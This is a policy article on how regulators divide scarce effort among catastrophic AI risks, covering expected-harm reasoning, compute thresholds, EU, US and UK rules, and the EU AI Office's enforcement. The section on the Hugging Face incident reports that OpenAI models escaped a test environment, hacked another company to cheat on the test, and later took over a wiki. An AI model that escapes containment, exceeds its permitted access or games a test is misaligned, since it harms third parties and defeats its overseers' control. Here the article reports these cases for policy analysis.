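# How regulators allocate effort under deep uncertainty about catastrophic AI risks

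## The allocation problem and why probabilities do not settle it

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) to address risks ranging from biased hiring software to catastrophes. Catastrophic AI risks are possible harms from AI on the scale of mass deaths or very large economic or institutional damage, though each law or study sets its own cut-off. The ones that governments discuss most are a large cyberattack, a pandemic engineered with AI's help, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can no longer correct it or shut it down.

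No public body can work on all of these risks at full strength. An engineer who is testing models for hacking skill cannot work on biology at the same time. Effort here means staff time, money, legal powers, computing access and political attention. A triage rule is a rule for deciding which risks, firms or interventions get scarce effort first. The word "triage" comes from emergency medicine, where staff sort patients before treating them. Some triage rules are written in statutes or spreadsheets, but many allocators follow one they have never written down.

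### Who allocates effort, and what they have to spend

Regulators hold the legal powers. The European Commission's AI Office, for example, can demand documents from the developers of the largest models and fine them, though its enforcement team is small for the job. Government testing institutes tend to have technical staff and early access to models, but little authority of their own over what a company releases. The UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has listed its resources as £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing, more than £15 million for grants, and the ability to test leading models before their public release.

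Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The American body began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform.

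Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored a bill that would write the federal AI security centre into law at $20 million a year. In June 2026 Obernolte called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal, conceding that it was "not possible right now to know" the right figure. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the same thing happened minutes later over a cap on the number of technical experts. That one legislator proposed budgets differing fivefold for the same bill suggests that spending in this field can be tied only loosely to risk.

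Standards bodies have little money to direct. They mainly allocate committee time, much of which the members' employers pay for. Funders have money but no legal powers. UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over the four years from 2026, only part of it for safety. Private funders include philanthropic foundations and, increasingly, AI companies.

One example of an actual allocation is the funding of around £600 million that the British government announced in October 2026. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) described it as largely for defence against health and security threats from AI. The security items in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) come to £415 million. Biosecurity gets £165 million, with £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats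 and £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures. Cyber defence gets £130 million, split between a centre for finding vulnerabilities and a programme of automated defences. The AI Security Institute gets an additional £120 million. OpenAI and Anthropic are to add up to £200 million in model credits for the biosecurity laboratory, so the largest single contribution may come in kind from two companies whose products the government also wants to test.

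That is roughly 40 percent for biology, 31 percent for cyber and 29 percent for testing and research on AI itself. The list includes no probabilities or estimates of harm. Someone judged this split sensible, but on what basis could anyone do so?

### Risk and deep uncertainty

Most later work relies on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure. An insurer does not know which houses will burn this year, but it knows from past experience roughly how many will, so it can group thousands of policies and turn its losses into a predictable cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases that nobody can measure this way, usually because the situation is "in a high degree unique" and there is no group of similar cases to count.

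Road safety regulators can measure the risks they manage. The US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, measures the damage, and writes standards from the results. It can repeat these tests to get more data. Catastrophic AI risks can't be measured this way, because there is no set of past AI catastrophes to count and nobody wants to cause one as a test.

Knight qualified the distinction in ways that matter for catastrophic risks. When only a single case is at stake, Knight thought, the two kinds of uncertainty make no difference to conduct, because people express their opinion as odds and act on it as they would on any other odds. This gives some support to attaching a probability to a one-off catastrophe. But Knight also noted that sensible people rarely treat a decision as wholly isolated, because errors in one case tend to cancel errors in others. Knight made an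 exception for decisions that put a person's whole fortune or life at stake, and catastrophic risks fall under it. A regulator that misjudges a hundred small hazards will be too strict on some and too lax on others, and may come out about right overall, but it may have no later chance to make up for misjudging the risk of a pandemic.

The hard cases are now called cases of deep uncertainty, in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. This definition comes from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study of long-term policy from the research institute RAND. All three parts apply to AI. Researchers dispute whether more capable systems will be harder to control, which is a disagreement about how actions lead to outcomes. Even researchers who agree on how a disaster would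 happen dispute how likely it is. And people who agreed on every fact could still differ over how to weigh a near-certain harm to thousands against a remote chance of harm to billions.

Uncertainty also comes in degrees. Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, set out four levels between complete certainty and total ignorance:

- Level 1: the future is clear enough that past data will serve as a guide, as with rubbish collection.
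- Level 2: analysts can attach probabilities to the possible futures and choose the policy with the best expected outcome. Picking a supermarket queue is their example.
- Level 3: analysts can describe a few plausible futures but cannot say how likely each one is. An umbrella left in the car is a reasonable answer.
- Level 4: there are many plausible futures, or people know only that they do not know. This is deep uncertainty.

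On this scale, choosing by expected outcomes belongs to Level 2. Marchau and colleagues add that at Level 4 more information will not reduce the uncertainty enough. If they are right, that is a reason not to simply wait for better numbers.

Not every AI risk belongs at Level 4. Criminals attack computer systems every day, and companies record what the attacks cost. Loss of control on a catastrophic scale has no such record. An allocator therefore has to compare risks at different levels, which creates a bias. Warner (2025), writing in *Recognising, Responding, Readying* as chief strategy adviser to New Zealand's maritime regulator, warns that people who bring risk tools to an uncertain situation notice the parts that look like ordinary risk and stop seeing the rest. An agency that scores every threat out of 25 will have plenty of evidence about cyber attacks and may overlook loss of control.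 Warner advises regulators to ask first whether the past is still a guide to the future, and to keep using risk methods wherever it is.

### The expected-harm rule

The standard answer to the allocation problem is to multiply the probability of each harm by its size, rank the risks by the resulting expected harm, and spend each unit of effort where it removes the most expected harm. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) call this practice probabilistic risk analysis in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, and grant that it is often useful when people understand the uncertainties well.

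Allocating effort requires knowing how much a unit of effort would reduce each risk as well as how large the risk is, so it is a mistake to stop after the ranking, as people often do. If *p* is the yearly probability of the harm, *h* its size, and *r* the fraction of the probability that a unit of effort removes, the unit is worth *p* × *h* × *r*. A vast danger that nobody knows how to reduce has an *r* near zero and should get little money under the rule, except perhaps for research into how to reduce it, while a modest danger with a cheap fix should get a good deal. The rule usually spreads the budget across several problems, because the first million spent on a problem usually does more than the fiftieth, and a careful allocator moves on once the next unit would do more good elsewhere.

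The arithmetic is hard to fault, but the inputs are unreliable. Predictions go badly wrong even in fields with good records. Most forecasts for the Channel Tunnel left out competition from budget airlines and price cuts by ferry operators. Marchau and colleagues note that twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still had not carried as many passengers as planners had promised.

A single assumption can determine the result of a policy analysis, as it did in a 2007 debate over American terrorism insurance. Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee that compensated insurers for losses from very large terrorist attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but both assumed that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND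 analysts studied the same question using robust decision making, a method that tests a plan against many possible futures. The analysts ran a model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities and found that the two most important were the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would later decide to cover. At almost any share other than zero, the two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion. Congress renewed the guarantee. More data on terrorist attacks would not have corrected the agencies' assumption, because it was about what Congress would do.

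### Three risks and three possible orders

The same thing happens with catastrophic AI risks, on a larger scale. The figures below are hypothetical and show how the rule behaves when the probabilities are in dispute.

| Risk | Yearly probability, low to high | Harm if it happens | Expected harm per year, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10 billion | $0.1 billion to $1 billion |
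| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | $1 trillion | $0.1 billion to $10 billion |
| Loss of control of an AI system | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100 | $100 trillion | $0.1 billion to $1,000 billion |

At the low ends of the probability ranges, the three risks tie on expected harm. At the high ends, the expected harm from loss of control is a hundred times that of the pandemic and a thousand times that of the cyberattack. But allocators can combine low estimates for some risks with high estimates for others, so they can apply the rule correctly and still rank the risks differently. An allocator who gives the cyberattack a 1 in 10 chance will put it first if they also put the pandemic below 1 in 1,000 and loss of control below 1 in 100,000, all of which are within the ranges. An allocator who takes the high figure for the pandemic and the low one for loss of control will put the pandemic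 first.

When experts disagree, an allocator can weight each estimate and take the average, which is the consistent approach for anyone prepared to defend the weights. But an estimate the allocator considers very unlikely can still determine the result. Suppose the allocator gives a 1 percent weight to the high estimate for loss of control and 99 percent to the low one. The expected harm is then about $10 billion a year, which matches the worst-case figure for the pandemic. Someone who is 99 percent sure that the pessimists are wrong by a factor of ten thousand would therefore still rank loss of control at the top. The budget also depends on which kind of average is used, a choice few ministers will know they have made. The ordinary midpoint of the loss-of-control range gives about $500 billion a year, while the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which many people find more natural for numbers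 spread this widely, gives $10 billion.

The table also makes the rule look better than it is by fixing the harms. Its figure of $100 trillion is close to the world's yearly output, but the parties disagree about whether that is a sensible value for a disaster that might leave no survivors.

Besides ranking the risks, regulators need to know how much spending would reduce each one. Suppose, again for illustration, that $100 million of work a year would cut the chance of the cyberattack by a tenth, and that the same money spent on loss of control would cut its chance by one part in ten thousand. At the high ends of the table, each programme would remove $0.1 billion of expected harm a year, even though the expected harm from loss of control is a thousand times larger. If the work on loss of control instead cut its chance by one part in a hundred, it would remove $10 billion a year. Network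 defenders can count the holes a programme has closed, but nobody can yet say with much confidence which of the two figures is nearer the truth for loss of control. The reduction in expected harm per dollar, which should guide the spending, is therefore at least as uncertain as the size of the risk.

The British package is surprisingly even given these numbers. An official could defend it by accepting the lower estimates, by arguing that the first pounds spent on any neglected problem achieve the most, or by declining to base the whole package on one disputed figure. These reasons would lead to different budgets next year.

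Delaying the allocation until the science improves is risky, and so is relying on a single forecast. *Regulating Under Uncertainty*, a report summarised in Down To Earth's *Governments must act on AI risks despite uncertainty, warns report*, says that governments may stifle the technology if they move against every hypothetical risk, but may lose the chance to steer it if they hold back. The report also says that companies hold most of the expertise, so a government that waits knows less than the firms it is waiting on. Lempert and colleagues describe two ways in which relying on a single forecast goes wrong: the parties argue about the forecast and never reach the decision, or they trust it and choose something that fails when the future turns out differently.

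Allocators and their advisers have therefore turned to other triage rules, sometimes in place of expected harm and often alongside it. Legislators write legal filters that single out certain developers, models and harms for scrutiny. Risk offices rank threats by likelihood and impact, and some bodies ask experts for estimates to use in the ranking. A regulator can separate what it can change from what it cannot, or look for the point in the AI supply chain where a small intervention affects the most activity. Allocators can also use decision rules that need no agreed probabilities, or build capabilities for responding to a crisis whatever its cause. They can spend money on gathering evidence and decide in advance which findings will trigger which actions.

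## Which developers, models and harms the law selects for scrutiny

Legislators determine much of how regulators allocate effort in advance, by deciding which harms, models and firms a law covers. A large part of the appeal of these legal filters is that officials can apply them without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe. For example, an official can check whether a company's revenue passed $500 million last year, but has no way to check whether the chance of losing control of its models passed one in a thousand.

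### Spending inspection time by risk

Most of these filters come from risk-based regulation, a method of deciding where to send inspectors. It became popular in Britain in the 1990s, when ministers worried that regulation was burdening industry. In a 2005 report to the British government, Philip Hampton urged regulators to concentrate on the businesses that most needed attention and to intervene elsewhere only when the case was clear. Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* calls the draft EU AI Act a clear descendant of Hampton's report.

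The legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin divide risk-based regulation into five tasks, described in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025). The regulator defines who or what is at risk, decides how much risk is tolerable, assesses the risks, sorts firms or activities into categories, and allocates its resources by category.

Suppose an agency oversees 1,000 firms and can make 320 visits a year. It scores 100 firms as high risk and visits each of them twice a year, which takes 200 visits. It scores another 400 as medium risk and visits each once every four years, which takes 100 visits a year. That leaves 20 visits for complaints about the other 500. The agency has accepted that some of those 500 will do harm it could have prevented. Australia's financial regulator has supervised banks and insurers by risk since 1999. Fry notes that it openly treats some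 failures as inevitable and tries to make them less likely.

The method works best where inspectors have something to count. European meat inspectors, for example, can test for salmonella and send suspect animals for further examination. An AI regulator oversees a few dozen firms whose products change every few months, and it has no past catastrophes to count. Fry argues that some AI technologies therefore present deep uncertainties that a regulator cannot score at all. Kaminski adds that complex systems tend to produce many tiny failures and a few enormous ones. A developer's record of small incidents is therefore much weaker evidence about its worst one than ten years of clean kitchens are about a restaurant's safety.

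Kaminski also objects to the categories themselves. A system just inside a high-risk category carries a full set of duties, while a nearly identical system just outside carries almost none, which Kaminski calls a cliff effect. Officials can also present the choice of how much risk to tolerate as a technical one, though it remains a policy choice even when expressed as a precise number.

Legislators who wrote rules for the most capable AI models still sorted what to scrutinize, but mostly without scoring risk. They instead used a list of harms, an amount of computation and, in some American states, a company's revenue.

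### Which harms count

Most of the EU's AI Act sorts AI by what people use it for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels, from nine banned practices such as social scoring, through high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applicants, down to uses with little or no risk. This scheme does not suit models that can do thousands of things, so legislators wrote separate rules for general-purpose AI models. These rules place the heaviest duties on models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread widely through products built on the model. The definition covers harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage.

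The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign as a way of showing that they comply, is more specific. It names four systemic risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: a model helps people to make or use such weapons.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: a model enables large, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
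- Harmful manipulation: a model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

A signatory with a covered model has to assess all four listed risks and look for others. It cannot skip loss of control even if its own staff think the chance is one in a million. The list thus partly replaces the probabilities used in the expected-harm rule, but it makes every developer devote some resources to every item.

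California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

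New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a different threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's text, including its threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The words "single incident" exclude many harms. An AI system that stole $100 from each of 20 million people would take $2 billion, but a developer could argue that this was 20 million small thefts. "Foreseeable and material" also reintroduces a judgement about likelihood without setting a threshold, and the developer makes that judgement first.

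These definitions separate catastrophes from ordinary harms but do not rank the catastrophes. The hypothetical cyberattack, pandemic and loss of control compared earlier all meet California's threshold, and the statute gives a regulator no guidance on which to work on first.

### Which models and firms count

The law selects models mainly by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Computation is counted in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed would take about a month to do that many. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

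| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Systemic risk, with no minimum number; four risks named in the Code | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | As in California |
| Training computation | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Revenue test | None | More than $500 million a year for the heaviest duties | More than $500 million a year for the heaviest duties |
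| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The revenue tests spare small companies the cost of compliance, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product on sale could train one of the world's most capable models and have less than $500 million in revenue. In California, it would still have to publish some information about the model and report critical safety incidents, but it would not have to write the safety framework that SB 53 requires of larger developers.

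Crossing the EU's threshold of 10^25 creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it, or of learning that it will, but may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having wide reach. California gave its officials less freedom. They review the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

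State and EU rules also differ on when they begin to apply to a model. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, notes that SB 53 counts computation used in later rounds of training and that an Illinois act makes development itself a trigger for regulation. Most of the states' disclosure duties still begin when a company deploys a model, but California also requires large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models in research and development before they reach the market, an exclusion that became important in July 2026.

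### What a compute threshold catches and misses

A developer or regulator can roughly estimate training computation, measured in operations, by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on).

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Multiplying six by its 405 billion parameters and its roughly 15.6 trillion training tokens gives an estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 training operations, nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25. Five months later Meta released Llama 3.3 70B and said that it performed about as well as the larger model. It was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the same calculation gives about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is under the threshold. If the two models have roughly the same capabilities, the threshold either wrongly excluded the smaller one or wrongly included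 the larger one. Far stronger models are in wide use by late 2026, so the second is the better description. An evaluator who spent three months on Llama 3.1 405B today would learn very little about catastrophic risk. The threshold was reasonable when Meta trained the model, but it is fixed, and developers have since learned to get more capability from each operation.

It is more worrying when a compute threshold misses a capable model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and the rule of thumb for estimating training compute counts only those in use. Training V3 therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had built from V3 with a comparatively small amount of further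 training. R1 roughly matched o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model, on tests of mathematics and programming. A regulator who looked only at models above either threshold would have missed R1, although it was one of the most capable systems in the world and anyone could download it.

Developers can also add capability without adding to the training compute total by training a small model on the answers of a large one, or by letting a model compute for longer when it answers a question. Developers are trying to save money anyway, so they may use these techniques without intending to evade the law.

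Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave what is probably the best defence of selecting models by training computation in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). More capable models generally take more computation to train, a developer can estimate the amount before training begins, and measuring it costs far less than testing a model for dangerous skills. A computation threshold also spares the great majority of developers, who never come near it. Heim and Koessler concluded that regulators should use computation as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and should rely on tests of the model itself to decide what the developer must do.

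Doctors use cheap screening tests in much the same way. They set the cutoff for a positive result low because a second, better test will clear most of the false alarms, while a patient the first test misses won't get a second. By that logic, the EU's lower threshold is better for a regulator with enough evaluators to run the second test, while a regulator with very few may do better with 10^26. The EU can also designate risky models that its threshold misses, but this only helps if someone at the Commission already suspects the model.

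The first filter also depends on honest reporting. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a group of civil-society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including those about computation.

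### How the AI Office chooses whom to examine

Developers' duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the AI Office had no enforcement powers for the first year. The Commission was still relying on goodwill in spring 2026, when European officials wanted to study Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to one of its models, while Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament about Mythos, reportedly because of short notice. A Commission spokesperson said that after August the Commission would ensure it had access to Mythos if needed.

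The EU AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require a developer to correct problems or reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that refusing a request for information is itself grounds for a fine.

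The AI Office unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If each examination took six people three months and the staff did nothing else, the unit could complete 24 a year. That might cover the leading models of a dozen companies, but not every version they release, so the AI Office has to choose which to examine.

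The AI Office began with letters, which take far less effort than evaluations, and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies, says that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The compute threshold worked as a first filter should, by determining which developers got the longer questionnaire.

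Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission did not send safety requests to every developer in that group, because it had already been in close contact with some of them for months. Recipients had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission separately sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, chosen because they had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored its informal enquiries.

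In both cases the AI Office spent its effort where it knew least. This makes sense for an agency short of staff, because a letter to a company that has already answered adds little. It also gives companies a reason to answer informal questions. But an open developer can still be dangerous, and a cooperative firm with an alarming model should rank above a silent one with a mediocre model.

If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it. Model evaluations and orders to take specific measures are later steps. An agency with 36 evaluators can manage this process only if most cases end in the early steps.

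The AI Office also relies on other people to report possible breaches. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes three new channels for this. Any person or company can complain about a suspected breach. Firms that build products on a general-purpose model can report that its developer has not met its obligations to them. People who work with AI developers can report breaches confidentially through a whistleblower tool. Complaints give the office evidence with little effort, but they tend to come from people who have already been harmed, so the office is unlikely to learn of a catastrophic risk this way before the harm occurs. The whistleblower tool is the most useful of the three for catastrophic risks, since a developer's own staff are likely to see the warning signs first.

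Developers must also put effort into managing risk themselves. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a commitment under which companies must decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. They must then give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This helps a small agency, which can check in an afternoon whether a company has a properly funded risk team but would need its whole unit to do that team's work. However, the check covers only how the company is organised, and a well-organised company can still misjudge its model.

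### The Hugging Face incident

The first serious case for the filters arose in July 2026, three weeks before the powers took effect. During an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking skills, two models, including its flagship GPT-5.6 Sol, got out of the test environment. They exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in order to cheat on the test. According to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), the models stole no customer data, and both companies have since strengthened their safeguards.

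Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company's blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The complaint is only partly fair, because OpenAI also disclosed the incident to the AI Office. Herbosch (2026) reports this disclosure in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* and thinks the Act required it. Still, the AI Office did not find the breach itself, which supports Benifei's broader point. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* adds that although Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own, almost everything the public knows comes from the company responsible.

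The incident also exposed a gap in the filter for models. Developers must assess risks and report serious incidents only once they place a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that the AI Office had a basis for acting because GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in Europe. Had the unreleased model acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report. Huxiu reports that outside safety experts later found that OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications during tests in May and let the training continue. An AI Office that could look only at released models would have had no reason to ask about those communications.

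Later cases raised other doubts about reporting. OpenAI filed a formal report after its agents took over a German wiki, but outside researchers had found the breakout before OpenAI or the AI Office did. In the RubyGems case, OpenAI filed no formal report, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office already knew about the case and was in contact with the company. The law requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but it is not entirely clear how serious an incident has to be.

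These events changed whom the AI Office examined. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that in October the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other firms. Constantin also notes that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

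It makes sense for a small agency to follow up incidents, because they provide hard evidence in a field that has little. But this focuses scrutiny on the companies that disclose them. OpenAI faced months of questions after publishing an account of its breach, which a developer that hid a similar breach would have avoided. Unless the AI Office can discover some incidents without the developer's help, following up incidents gives companies a reason to hide them, and fines for failing to report will deter only those that expect to be caught.

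### What the EU decided could wait

EU legislators postponed the rules for high-risk AI in a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. The rules for stand-alone systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, the same day as the AI Office's new powers. They now apply sixteen months later, from 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, were delayed by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

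The Omnibus left the August 2026 powers over general-purpose models unchanged, and The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026) reports that it strengthened the AI Office's position on such models. It also banned AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, with effect from 2 December 2026. Legislators thus allocated effort by prioritising one harm, keeping the systemic-risk rules on schedule and delaying the rules for high-risk uses. The delay leaves job applicants, borrowers and students waiting for protection from harms that are smaller than a pandemic but much better documented.

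Expected harm could justify that order, given a high enough estimate of catastrophic risk, but it is doubtful that anyone did the calculation. Readiness probably did more than any comparison of harms to decide which rules went first. The technical standards were late, and the national authorities that will enforce most of the high-risk rules were not ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact would be. The AI Office already existed and had a few dozen firms to supervise.

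### Choosing models one at a time

The American federal government took a different route on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. According to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, the government designates "covered frontier models" through a classified benchmarking process, and their developers can give the government up to 30 days to assess a new model before they share it with trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order rules out any mandatory licence.

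In principle, selecting models by tested capability avoids both errors of a compute threshold. Classified tests could have selected R1 and excluded Llama 3.1 405B. But a developer cannot look up a classified threshold, and outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it evenly. The administration completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October), Conner (2026) notes that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

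On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models. Until then, American officials had mostly used such controls on AI chips. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. In practice the public lost access too, until Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to do so. It got approval for a broad launch in July.

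Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the sequence amounts to licensing, because no developer can treat a request as voluntary after watching what happened to Anthropic. The Center criticizes the administration, but the timing supports the inference. The approach also takes little regulatory effort. One action against Anthropic changed its main rival's release plans within two weeks, without a large inspectorate or an act of Congress.

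This approach takes little effort because it leaves out the parts of regulation that constrain the regulator. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but notes that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials selected Anthropic because its models were the most dangerous or because the company was out of favour. The EU's threshold is crude, but a company can calculate whether a model exceeds it, and a court can check the calculation.

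The federal framework also has a large gap because it leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports. It therefore doesn't cover China's Kimi K3 and Qwen, whose developers were unlikely to join a voluntary review anyway. In the EU, an open licence exempts a developer from some duties, but not from those for models with systemic risk. A Chinese company that offers such a model on the European market owes the AI Office the same risk assessments and incident reports as OpenAI does.

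## Ranking risks by likelihood and impact

California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice list catastrophes without ranking them. Governments that want a ranking usually score each risk by its likelihood and the damage it would do, then plot the scores on a grid called a risk matrix. The British government has published such a ranking since 2008. The British system's reputation makes it a fair test of the method. In a House of Lords debate (2023), Lord Arbuthnot recalled an official's assurance that governments around the world regarded it as a gold standard.

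### From scenario to score

The National Security Risk Assessment is the UK government's classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country, and the National Risk Register is the public version. The government published the latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026, along with *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*. The register contains 87 stand-alone risks and 8 linked scenarios.

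Each risk has an owner, the department that handles the subject day to day. The owner writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible form of the risk excluding highly unlikely extremes. The House of Lords committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) called this scenario a "subjective judgement" that falls somewhere between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one. Official guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) encourages owners to consult their chief scientific adviser, other departments, the intelligence agencies, industry and academics, but leaves the choice to them.

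The owner then scores the scenario's impact and likelihood, each from 1 to 5. Impact covers seven kinds of harm, including those to human welfare, essential services, the economy and security, and the most severe consequences count most toward the score. Panels of outside and government experts review the result. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), each panel has an independent chair.

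Sources differ on how far ahead the owners look. The Lords committee gave two years in 2021, some critics still do, and the Cabinet Office gives "two to five years". According to the guide, officials now use five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for malicious risks such as cyberattacks, because malicious threats change faster. The same likelihood score therefore implies a lower yearly probability for a risk assessed over five years than for one assessed over two.

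| Likelihood score | Chance within the period | Yearly odds, non-malicious (five years) | Yearly odds, malicious (two years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 1 in 2,500 | Under 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200 |
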